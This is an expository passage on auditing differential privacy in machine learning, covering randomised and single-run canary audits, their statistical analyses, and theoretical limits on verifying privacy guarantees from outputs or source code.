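The definition of differential privacy refers to two fixed datasets, so a test with random canaries needs some justification. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, provide it with a definition that they call lifted differential privacy. The tester draws two datasets D₀ and D₁ and an output set R at random, from any joint distribution that always makes D₀ and D₁ neighbours. The draw must be independent of the mechanism's own randomness. The mechanism satisfies the lifted definition if, for every such distribution,

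P[M(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₀) ∈ R] + δ,

where the probabilities now cover both the draw and the mechanism's noise.

This is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy. If the inequality holds for every fixed choice of D₀, D₁ and R, averaging both sides shows that it holds for a random choice. Conversely, a fixed choice is a distribution that always gives the same result, so the lifted inequality implies the original one. A violation of the lifted inequality therefore proves that some fixed pair and output set violate the original, although the test may not identify which.

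Randomising can still make a violation harder to see, because it averages strong and weak canaries together. In the earlier patient count with half the required noise, the pair ε is 2 when the added person is a patient and 0 when the person is healthy. If the tester adds a patient or a healthy person with equal probability, the output is 1 or more an average of 28% of the time with the extra person and 7% without. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.43, which is enough to refute the claimed ε of 1 but understates the true ε of 2.

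Randomising the canaries lets the tester use each trained model for many tests. Pillutla and colleagues train some models with K random canaries and others with K − 1. A model with K canaries gives K results, one for each canary. Because the canaries all come from the same distribution, a newly drawn canary has the same relation to a model with K − 1 canaries as the one left out. The tester can therefore draw as many new canaries as needed and test them all on that model, instead of training K kinds of model that each leave out a different canary. Under the substitution rule, the tester needs only the models with K canaries, because the new canaries can be tested on those too.

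Comparing models trained with K fixed canaries to models trained with none would also give many results per model, but the guarantee would then only limit the privacy loss to Kε, as with repeated copies of a poisoned record.

### How many runs this saves

Results from the same model are not independent, so 64 canaries in one model give less information than 64 separate runs. The variance of the average of 64 independent results would be 64 times smaller than the variance for one canary, but with a correlation of 0.05 between any two results, it is only about 15 times smaller. Pillutla and colleagues estimate the correlations from the data and widen the confidence interval accordingly. Their experiments use a version of the interval that is exact only in the limit of many runs.

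In simulations of the Gaussian mechanism, testing with many random canaries at once needed 4 to 16 times fewer trials than testing with one. For example, it reached an empirical ε of 0.85 with 4,096 trials instead of 65,536. Extra canaries eventually stop helping, because each one adds randomness that partly hides the others. Pillutla and colleagues suggest using about √n canaries for n trials.

The reduction in trials was smaller for trained models. On Fashion-MNIST and Purchase-100, using 16 canaries reduced the number of trials by an average factor of 2.3 for poisoned records and 3.0 for random gradients. Each type of canary needed fewer trials than the single-canary baseline in 11 of 12 settings, and over 40% more in the other. Even cutting 1,000 trials by a factor of three would leave hundreds of models to train.

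### Auditing with a single training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduces the number of training runs to one. The tester prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training the model, the tester scores every canary, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

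Differential privacy limits how many of these guesses can be right. Suppose the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy, and fix its output and the results of all the coins before the i-th. Before anyone sees the output, the i-th coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Changing it adds or removes one record, so the output is at most e^ε times as likely with one result as with the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guessing the coin correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This holds whatever the earlier coins were, so the number of correct guesses out of r is no more likely to reach any given value than a binomial count with r trials and success probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

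If v of the r guesses are correct, the empirical ε at 95% confidence is the largest ε for which

P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v] ≤ 0.05.

With 75 correct guesses out of 100, the result is 0.70. With 750 out of 1,000, it is 0.98, and as the number of guesses grows at the same accuracy, it approaches ln 3, or about 1.10. When δ is positive, the right-hand side of the guarantee has an extra term of at most 2mδ, and usually much less.

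Some earlier audits also tested many canaries on one model, but they treated the results as independent without proving this was valid. The argument here allows the canaries to affect one another in any way. These effects can lower the audit's result but cannot cause false alarms.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image model trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 gradient canaries that each changed a different parameter. The tester could see every intermediate model. For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the empirical lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At a claimed ε of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. Steinke and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are slightly optimistic because they tried several numbers of guesses on the same data and reported the best result.

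*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant in which the tester groups the canaries into sets of K, includes one at random from each set, and guesses which one it was. The same use of Bayes' rule limits the accuracy of these guesses to e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), where ε is the guarantee under substitution. At ε = 1 and K = 10, the limit is 23%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. A correct guess is stronger evidence than a correctly guessed coin flip because it is less likely to be luck.

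### What a single run misses

For each canary, a single-run audit compares two mixtures of datasets, one with the canary and one without, because the tester does not know the other coin flips. The result also averages over many canaries and depends on the one output the mechanism happened to produce. It therefore does not measure the pair ε of any particular pair of datasets.

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) show that each of these differences can hide even an infinite ε. Their simplest example of interference is a mechanism that publishes the exclusive-or (XOR) of its input bits: 1 if an odd number of bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three canaries, each with a bit of 1 if the tester includes it and 0 if not, and the output is 1. The bits could then be 100, 010, 001 or 111. The first canary is present in two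 of these four combinations, so the tester can do no better than guess at random whether it was included. The same is true of the other two canaries.

An ordinary audit of the same mechanism would succeed. If the tester fixes the second and third bits and changes only the first, the output changes every time, so the pair ε is infinite. The single-run audit fails only because the other canaries are unknown, whereas differential privacy has to protect against an attacker who knows every other record.

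Summation has a similar effect, which is more relevant to model training. Suppose a mechanism publishes, without noise, how many of 100 canaries were included. The count is usually close to 50, and the best strategy is to guess that all were included if it is above 50 and none if it is below. On average, only 54% of these guesses are right.

Keinan and colleagues' other two examples do not involve interference:

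- A mechanism publishes one randomly chosen record. It exposes one canary completely, but a single correct guess proves nothing, because a blind guess is right half the time.
- A mechanism publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, then 99 audits in 100 will find no leak.

Keinan and colleagues prove that these three problems account for the entire gap between the best possible single-run result and the true ε. The result can approach the true ε as the number of canaries grows only if the output reveals almost as much as ε allows about an unlimited number of them, even to someone who doesn't know the other coin flips. Mechanisms that process each record separately, such as randomised response applied to each person's answer, meet this condition.

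### How much of the gap comes from interference?

Much of the shortfall in the CIFAR-10 results must have a cause other than interference between canaries. DP-SGD sums gradients, so canaries can interfere with one another when their gradients overlap, but Steinke and colleagues prevented this overlap by giving each canary its own parameter.

The cause is that most outputs of a Gaussian mechanism reveal much less than the worst ones. In the earlier example of one full-batch step, the noise has standard deviation C and the true ε is 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. Suppose 5,000 canaries each have their own parameter and do not interfere. Each score is then normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 if the tester included the canary and 0 if not. A tester who guesses on every canary will be right 69% of the time, which gives an empirical ε of about 0.76. Guessing only on the 50 highest and 50 lowest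 scores raises the accuracy to 95% and the empirical ε to about 2.2. Other numbers of guesses do no better, so even perfect canaries give only half the true ε.

Some interference can be worth accepting. Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD on a model with 1,000 parameters at a claimed ε of 2, allowing 100 guesses. With one canary per parameter, the empirical ε averaged 0.49. With eight per parameter, it rose to 0.62, because a larger set of canaries contains more extreme scores to choose from. Beyond a certain number of canaries, the interference outweighed this benefit.

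They also propose an adaptive audit, in which the tester learns the result of each coin flip before considering the next canary. Suppose two canaries share a parameter and the tester sees their exact count. If the count is 0 or 2, the tester knows both coins. If it is 1, the tester can skip the first canary, learn its coin and then be certain about the second. The audit remains valid because the limit on each guess holds even when the tester knows the earlier coins. In a test on a single full-batch step, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per parameter, while the adaptive one kept improving.

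### Using the scores instead of guesses

Turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information, so Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves. For each canary, they measure the component of every noisy update along the canary's gradient and add these up over the training run. A sum of thousands of small independent contributions is close to normal, so they fit one normal distribution to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded canaries. They then take the smallest ε consistent with the uncertainty in the two means and standard deviations.

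The three main methods have been compared on the same task, with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a claimed ε of 8 and access to every intermediate model:

| Method | Empirical ε |
|---|---|
| Counting correct guesses (Steinke and colleagues) | 3.3 |
| Guesses analysed with a full curve of error rates | 4.7 |
| Normal distributions fitted to the scores (Agrawal and colleagues) | 6.7 |

The first figure is close to the 3.5 that Steinke and colleagues obtained. All three methods start from similar canaries, so the improvement from 3.3 to 6.7 comes from the statistical analysis, not from a worse pair of datasets.

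The higher figure depends on stronger assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the normal approximation is accurate if the canary's gradient always has length C and the other records contribute nothing in its direction. A programming error could break these conditions. At δ = 0.00001, ε depends on outputs that occur about once in 100,000 runs, so a few thousand scores are too few to check whether the tails are normal. Counting correct guesses gives a weaker bound, but it is valid for any mechanism.

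*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) takes a more general approach, treating the coin flips as a message and the mechanism as a noisy channel. This makes it possible to work out when a single-run audit can succeed. Agrawal and colleagues say that this line of work, continued in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, also ranks the scores to select the most reliable guesses.

### Choosing a set of records that do not interfere

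Some testers can only insert records and see the finished model. *UniAud* (2025) notes that their single-run audits give much looser results than audits with access to the training process, partly because real records depend on one another. Two similar images change the model in similar ways, so the model may do well on one because it was trained on the other.

*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil et al., 2026) analyses this effect in linear regression with two canaries. Suppose the training data consist of two records with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 0, so the fitted coefficients are both 0. Adding a canary with features (1, 0) and label 1 raises the first coefficient to 0.5. A second canary with the same features and label then has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1, even though it was left out of the training data. If its features were (0, 1) instead,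 its error would still be 1. In general, the first canary has no effect on the second if their features are at right angles, after adjusting for how the training data vary in each direction.

This conflicts with the methods for crafting a single canary. ClipBKD, for example, finds the direction in which the data vary least, so using it to make 1,000 canaries would produce 1,000 copies of the same one. Pillutla and colleagues adapted it by drawing canaries at random from several low-variance directions at right angles to one another.

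Metagradient optimisation instead uses gradients to improve a whole set of canary images. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni and colleagues train a model on a random selection of the canaries and compare its loss on those with its loss on the rest. They then calculate how each pixel affects this gap through the entire training process, change the images to widen it, and repeat. To save time, they do this with a small model trained without differential privacy. The resulting images also worked for auditing larger models trained with DP-SGD, and in some cases more than doubled the empirical ε.

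Dagréou and colleagues object that this method does nothing specific to prevent interference, and that it trains a new model for every update of the canaries, which can cancel out the computation saved by auditing in a single run.

Their alternative, IBIS, begins with ordinary training records. It estimates how much removing each record would change the model's loss on that record (self-influence) and on other records (cross-influence). It first picks the record with the highest self-influence, then repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest ratio of self-influence to largest cross-influence with the records already chosen. If one candidate has a self-influence of 10 and a largest cross-influence of 5, and another has 6 and 1, the ratios are 2 and 6, so IBIS picks the second even though it is less detectable on its own.

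IBIS then adjusts the chosen records by numerical optimisation. It rewards canaries that are easy to detect and penalises pairs whose representations in the model point in similar directions. Because the canaries should then have little effect on one another, IBIS does not need to try different selections of them. It compares one model trained on all the canaries with a fixed reference model, and updates the first model slightly after each change instead of retraining it.

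In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, IBIS gave higher estimates of privacy leakage than earlier methods for crafting single-run canaries, and reduced the computation needed to craft them by a factor of up to 100. Its theory is exact only for simple models such as linear regression, so for neural networks both the influence estimates and the right-angle rule are approximations. These gains are not comparable with the 6.7 from Agrawal and colleagues, because their tester could insert gradients and watch every training step.

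## What can be proved about the distance from the true worst case

Every search described so far produces a pair of datasets and a lower bound on the true ε, but it doesn't establish how much worse the untested pairs could be. A short proof shows that they could be worse by any amount if the tester sees only the mechanism's outputs and knows nothing else about it.

### A secret dataset

Suppose each dataset holds the yes/no answers of 50 people, and neighbours differ in one person's answer. A mechanism outputs a blank on every dataset except one secret dataset, which it publishes in full. Its true ε is infinite at every δ below 1, because its output on the secret dataset always differs from its output on any neighbour.

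There are 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) possible datasets, so a tester who tries a billion of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the secret one. Searching in a clever order doesn't help, because each miss rules out only that dataset.

Compare this mechanism with one that outputs a blank on every dataset, so that its ε is 0. Unless the tester happens to try the secret dataset, the two mechanisms give identical outputs, and the tester has to reach the same verdict on both. Suppose a test produces an upper limit on the true ε that is correct at least 95% of the time for every mechanism. For the mechanism with the secret dataset, the only correct upper limit is infinity, so the test must return infinity at least 95% of the time. It must then return infinity almost as often for the mechanism that only outputs blanks, which makes the limit useless even when the true ε is 0.

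The argument has four premises:

- The tester sees only outputs.
- The possible datasets far outnumber those that the tester can try.
- The mechanism's behaviour on one dataset may have nothing to do with its behaviour on the others.
- The guarantee has to hold on every dataset, including the secret one.

In *Eureka*, Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about estimating the smallest δ for which a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private, given ε. The theorem covers mechanisms on n-bit datasets that run in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For these mechanisms, no polynomial-time estimator that has access only to outputs can guarantee an error below 1/2 with probability noticeably greater than 1/2.

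The theorem is false as printed, with β required to be above 1/2. An estimator could ignore the mechanism and toss a coin to answer either 1/4 or 3/4. One of these is always within 1/4 of the correct δ, so the estimator succeeds at least half the time. The proof assumes a success probability above 1/2, so Lu and colleagues evidently meant β to be below 1/2.

The proof uses a guessing game. A referee picks a dataset D at random, then tosses a coin to choose which of two mechanisms to give a player, who must guess which one it is. The first mechanism ignores its input, and the second behaves the same way except on D. A player with polynomial time can try only a tiny share of the 2ⁿ datasets, so the player can do little better than chance. An accurate estimator would let the player win more often, because it would report a small δ for the first mechanism and a large δ for the second.

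In the printed proof, the first mechanism outputs a fair coin toss, and the second does the same except that it always outputs 1 on D. At ε = 0, the smallest valid δ for the second mechanism is 1/2, but the proof assumes it is close to 1. The argument therefore works only for α below 1/4. Replacing the coin toss with a blank output, as in the 50-bit example, raises that δ to 1, and the proof then works for every α below 1/2.

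### The difficulty that remains when the pair is known

A test can miss a violation even with the right pair of datasets, because the output that reveals it may be rare. In Ding and colleagues' earlier example, the right input, [1], produces that output only about once in 8,100 runs, a probability of e^(−9). If the probability were e^(−30), a test of a billion runs would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it.

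Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, work out how many times a tester must run a mechanism on a known pair of neighbouring datasets. The tester must accept any private mechanism, and reject any mechanism that misses the guarantee by more than a margin α, each with probability at least 2/3. For pure differential privacy, no finite number of runs is enough.

The proof uses two mechanisms that nearly always give the same common output. Suppose that on D, both give a rare output with probability e^(−21). On D′, the first gives the rare output with probability e^(−20) and the second with probability e^(−40). The first then has an ε of 1 and the second an ε of 19. With 10 million runs on each dataset, a tester has at least a 97% chance of seeing only the common output, whichever mechanism is being tested. More runs would separate these two mechanisms, but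 for any number of runs fixed in advance, the rare output can be made so rare that the tester can't reliably tell the mechanisms apart.

A tester who decides while sampling whether to continue faces the same problem. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that no such procedure can estimate the pair ε to any fixed precision for all mechanisms. The procedure must eventually stop, and the revealing output may be too rare to have appeared by then.

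Testing is possible when δ is positive because ignoring very rare outputs introduces only a small error in δ. Gilbert and McMillan show that if the probability of every output set changes by at most 0.001 on each dataset, the smallest valid δ changes by at most 0.001 × (1 + e^ε). Their test counts how often each output occurs on D and D′, puts the frequencies into the formula for the hockey-stick divergence, and compares the result with the claimed δ.

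The table gives the number of runs per dataset, ignoring constant factors and the dependence on ε. Here k is the number of possible outputs and q is the probability of the rarest one. In the last column, the tester also has a description of the output distributions and may reject the mechanism if that description is wrong.

| Guarantee | From outputs alone | With an untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
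| Pure (margin α in ε) | No finite number is enough | (ln k)/(α²q²) |
| Approximate (margin α in δ) | k/α² | √k/α² |

Both k and α cause problems in practice. Suppose the tester wants to detect an excess of 0.00001 in δ. If the excess comes from an output that occurs about half the time, the standard error of that output's frequency is still 0.00001 after 2.5 billion runs. As for k, a sparse vector mechanism that gives ten "above" or "below" reports has up to 1,024 possible outputs, and each further report can double that number.

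If k is huge, the outputs may never repeat. Suppose the 50-bit codes are split once, at random, into two secret halves, and a mechanism outputs a random code from one half for D and from the other half for D′. A single output reveals the dataset to anyone who knows the halves, so δ is 1. A tester who runs the mechanism a million times on each dataset will almost certainly see two million different codes, just as they would if both datasets used all the codes.

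Shi and Ma avoid this problem by assuming that the ratio of the two output densities only rises, or only falls, as the output increases. The best output set is then everything above or below some cut-off. Under this assumption, their test passes private mechanisms and catches violations above a certain size, with error rates that shrink as the number of runs increases. Laplace and Gaussian noise of fixed scale meet the condition, but the mechanism with secret codes does not. A tester cannot confirm the condition from outputs alone.

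Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying a guarantee takes at least as many runs as breaking it. If r runs per dataset are enough for a reliable test, then every mechanism that misses the guarantee by more than α has a pair that an attacker can tell apart from r outputs. For example, randomised response with ε = 0.03 reports the true answer 50.75% of the time. An attacker needs about 800 reports of the same answer to identify it with probability 2/3, so a tester needs at least that many runs to reject a claim that this mechanism satisfies ε = 0.01. At ε = 3, a single report is right 95% of the time, so one is enough for the attacker. Strong guarantees therefore take many runs to check, even on the right pair.

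### What the source code can settle

If a program stores its secret dataset openly, anyone who reads the code can find it. The program can instead store a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse, and compare it with the hash of each input. If the datasets are a few hundred bits long, someone reading the code could tell that some dataset triggers the leak without being able to find it.

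In general, no algorithm can decide from the code whether a program is private. Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs*, even for programs with one bit of input and one bit of output. Such a program has only one pair of neighbouring inputs, so the difficulty does not come from choosing the pair. They show that a method for deciding privacy could also decide whether any given computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For example, a program could simulate a computation one step at a time. After each step it tosses a coin, and on heads it outputs 0 and quits. If the simulated computation finishes first, the program outputs its private input bit. The program violates pure differential privacy exactly when the simulated computation would eventually finish.

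Barthe and colleagues also describe a class of programs for which an algorithm can always decide whether the program is differentially private. The inputs and outputs must come from finite sets, the noise may affect only which branch the program takes, and the program may not draw new noise inside a loop. A program can still handle a fixed number of queries if each step is written out separately. Randomised response, noisy max and the sparse vector technique all fit when their inputs are limited to a finite set.

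The tool calculates the probability of each output as a formula in ε and then checks the privacy inequality for all positive ε at once. In one example, the sparse vector technique receives two query answers, each 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0, and stops after one "above" report, so there are four possible inputs and three possible outputs. At ε = 1, the output "below, above" has probability 0.25 on the answers [0, 1] and 0.20 on [1, 1], a ratio of about 1.2, well under the limit of 2.72. Such a result is a proof for these four inputs, but it doesn't cover longer lists or larger answers.

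Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2021), in *On Linear Time Decidability of Differential Privacy for Programs with Unbounded Inputs*, consider inputs without a size limit. Bhusal, Sistla and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions*, consider programs that use Gaussian noise and have no loops. Their method calculates probabilities to any desired precision and can decide (ε, δ)-privacy for all but a finite number of values of δ. Exceptions arise because, if the claimed δ exactly equals the true one, no approximation, however precise, can show whether the program is within the limit.

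Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2019), in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private*, study programs that work on bits and toss fair coins. Checking pure differential privacy for these programs involves searching for a pair of neighbouring datasets and an output that reveal a violation, and counting the coin tosses that lead to that output. The problem is complete for coNP^#P, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be much harder. It is just as hard when only the input is long, so that the search is mainly over datasets, or when only the output is long.

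Approximating ε is hard too. Gaboardi and colleagues build a program that evaluates a logical formula on the dataset and releases the result with little noise. If the formula gives the same result on every dataset, the release reveals nothing. Otherwise, the formula is true on some dataset and false on another. Changing the first into the second one bit at a time flips the result at some step, and the two datasets on either side of that step have a large pair ε. Estimating ε to within a fixed error would therefore settle whether the formula's result ever changes, which is an NP-hard question, so no efficient algorithm can do it for all such programs unless P = NP.

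These results are about the hardest programs, not typical ones. CheckDP, described earlier, found proofs or counterexamples for standard mechanisms in seconds or minutes.

### Do real mechanisms hide their faults?

Gilbert and McMillan's analysis allows for a company that deliberately misleads the tester. One can object that nobody builds a secret dataset into a mechanism, and that StatDP needed only seven patterns to expose a range of common faults. Gilbert and McMillan similarly call Ding and colleagues' results promising when violations are frequent.

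But ordinary code also contains faults that very few datasets reveal. Gaboardi and colleagues mention coding errors and proofs whose assumptions fail on finite computers. Two examples are the rounding error in floating-point sums, which the 17 values expose, and the count that wraps round from 255 to 0. Both faults are accidental, and a tester who chose datasets at random could easily miss them.

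The chance of finding such a fault depends on how the tester chooses datasets. If the tester draws a count uniformly from 0 to 999 and adds one person, the count crosses a multiple of 256 in 0.3% of cases, so 1,000 tries would reveal the fault with 95% probability. Counts from 0 to 9 would never reveal it. In a 32-bit counter, the same fault occurs at one value in 4.3 billion, so random counts would almost never reveal it. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect tests to find many faults, but no upper limit on ε when a test finds none.

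### Assumptions that make an upper bound possible

If the set of possible datasets is small, the tester can try them all. Suppose ten people each answer one yes/no question, which gives 1,024 datasets and 5,120 neighbouring pairs under substitution. A mechanism reports whether most of them said yes, and the report is correct with probability 0.731, so the true ε is 1. The tester runs it 100,000 times on each dataset, about 100 million runs in all, and splits the permitted 5% chance of error among the datasets. Every frequency is then accurate to within about 0.006, and the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true ε is no more than about 1.06. With 50 people, the same method would need more than 10²⁰ runs.

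Symmetry can reduce the number of datasets that need testing. If a mechanism's output depends only on how many of the 50 people said yes, there are 51 cases to test instead of 2⁵⁰, and 50 neighbouring pairs instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁶. Gaussian noise is another example, since its symmetry made random canaries as good as crafted ones. Outputs alone can't confirm symmetry, because the mechanism with the secret dataset looks symmetrical in almost every test. The mechanism's designer can guarantee it by having a short, trusted piece of code count the answers and pass only the total to the rest of the program.

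The remaining approach is to assume that similar datasets give similar output distributions, so that a test on one dataset also constrains the results for similar datasets. Gorla and colleagues develop this idea for local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise to their own value before sending it and any two values count as neighbours. Let p(z|x) be the density of the report z given a value x between 0 and 1. If changing x to x′ changes this density by at most D·|x − x′|, and the density is never below τ, then its logarithm changes by at most D·|x − x′|/τ.

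The tester divides the interval from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and tests all pairs of midpoints. Every value is within 1/(2k) of a midpoint. Moving both values of an untested pair to their nearest midpoints therefore changes the privacy loss by at most twice D/(2kτ), so

true ε ≤ (largest pair ε among the midpoints) + D/(kτ).

For example, take Laplace noise of scale 2, restricted so that reports stay between 0 and 1. Gorla and colleagues calculate D = 1.27, and their smoothness condition gives τ = 0.68. With 57 midpoints, the extra term is 0.033. The two outermost midpoints have a pair ε of 0.491, so the true ε is between 0.491 and 0.524. The true ε is 0.5, the pair ε of the values 0 and 1.

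These figures assume that the tester knows each pair ε exactly. To estimate it from samples, Gorla and colleagues also assume that the density changes gradually with the output z. Their formula would require several hundred million runs for each midpoint here, although in one of their experiments about 1/400 of the runs required by the formula were enough.

Much of the proved limit on ε comes from the smoothness assumptions. In this example, the density is assumed to change with z at a rate of at most 0.64. Any such density on the interval from 0 to 1 lies between 0.68 and 1.32, so even before any test, no pair can have an ε above ln(1.32/0.68), or 0.66. Testing the 57 midpoints lowers this limit only to 0.524.

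A mechanism may also break the assumptions. Gorla and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could lie about smoothness as well as about ε. They suggest checking whether neighbouring bars in a histogram of the outputs have similar heights. This check can detect a density that jumps as the output changes, but not one that jumps as the data change. For example, if a mechanism releases the exact value only when x is between 0.3141 and 0.3142, testing the 57 midpoints will not detect this.

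The method also becomes impractical for longer inputs. A dataset of ten people with one value each would need at least 57¹⁰ grid points, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. The method suits local privacy because each mechanism in that setting receives only one person's value.

### Guarantees for some datasets only

The fourth premise is that the guarantee must hold on every dataset. Lu and colleagues drop it by defining relative differential privacy. The tester lists a set T of datasets, and the (ε, δ) inequality must hold in both directions between each dataset in T and every dataset obtained by removing one of its records. A dataset of 10,000 people has only 10,000 such neighbours, but there may be no limit to the records someone could add. If T contains every possible dataset, this is ordinary differential privacy. A tester who later adds datasets to T keeps the old results and takes the largest ε and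 δ among the old and new ones.

A hospital that always analyses the same patient register could use this to assert that removing any one patient from that register changes the output by no more than ε and δ allow. The assertion would not cover next year's register. It may also be uninformative about the mechanism. In the earlier example of a median of 101 zeros, the relative ε is 0, although the mechanism leaks far more on other data. Publishing that 0 would itself reveal that no single patient can move the register's median.

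Relative privacy makes the list of datasets manageable, but the tester still has to measure each pair. Lu and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell outputs on D from outputs on D′, and prove that the estimated δ approaches the correct value as the number of runs increases. They acknowledge that no fixed number of runs guarantees a given accuracy for all mechanisms. They report that reducing the error in δ to 0.00001 takes 67 million samples and about ten minutes. If that is the time for one pair, testing one pair for each patient in a register of 10,000 would take about 69 days on one machine.

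The tester can instead ask for privacy on most datasets from a known distribution. *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (Dixit, Jha and Thakurta, 2012) allows a set of bad datasets with total probability at most β, and requires the privacy inequality to hold for all neighbouring pairs outside it. If all 50-bit datasets are equally likely, the mechanism with the secret dataset meets this definition with β = 2⁻⁵⁰, because the bad set contains only that dataset.

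A tester for pure differential privacy picks random neighbouring pairs, looks up their exact output probabilities and answers NO if any output's privacy loss is outside [−ε, ε]. For datasets of independent bits, Dixit and colleagues prove that if violating pairs are rare enough, setting aside a small share of the datasets removes every violation. The number of pairs to test grows polynomially with the number of bits, rather than with the number of datasets.

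The tester can assert that the mechanism is not ε-differentially private after a NO, and that it satisfies pure differential privacy after a YES, with an ε equal to or slightly above the claimed one, except on datasets with total probability at most β. The tester chooses the error rate for a wrong YES. The main obstacle is that the test needs the exact probability of every output on any dataset, which a tester who can only run the mechanism doesn't have.

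Gilbert and McMillan analyse a version of differential privacy in which the privacy inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − γ over random pairs of neighbouring datasets. Each pair consists of a randomly drawn dataset and a copy with one record replaced by another random one. If a tester reliably checks 3,000 such pairs and finds no violation, they can assert with 95% confidence that fewer than one random pair in 1,000 violates the inequality. This result is meaningful only if the sampling distribution matches the data that the mechanism will receive in use.

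Even then, the assertion is about an average over people. If all the violations involve patients with one rare diagnosis, the mechanism could expose every one of those patients and still pass.
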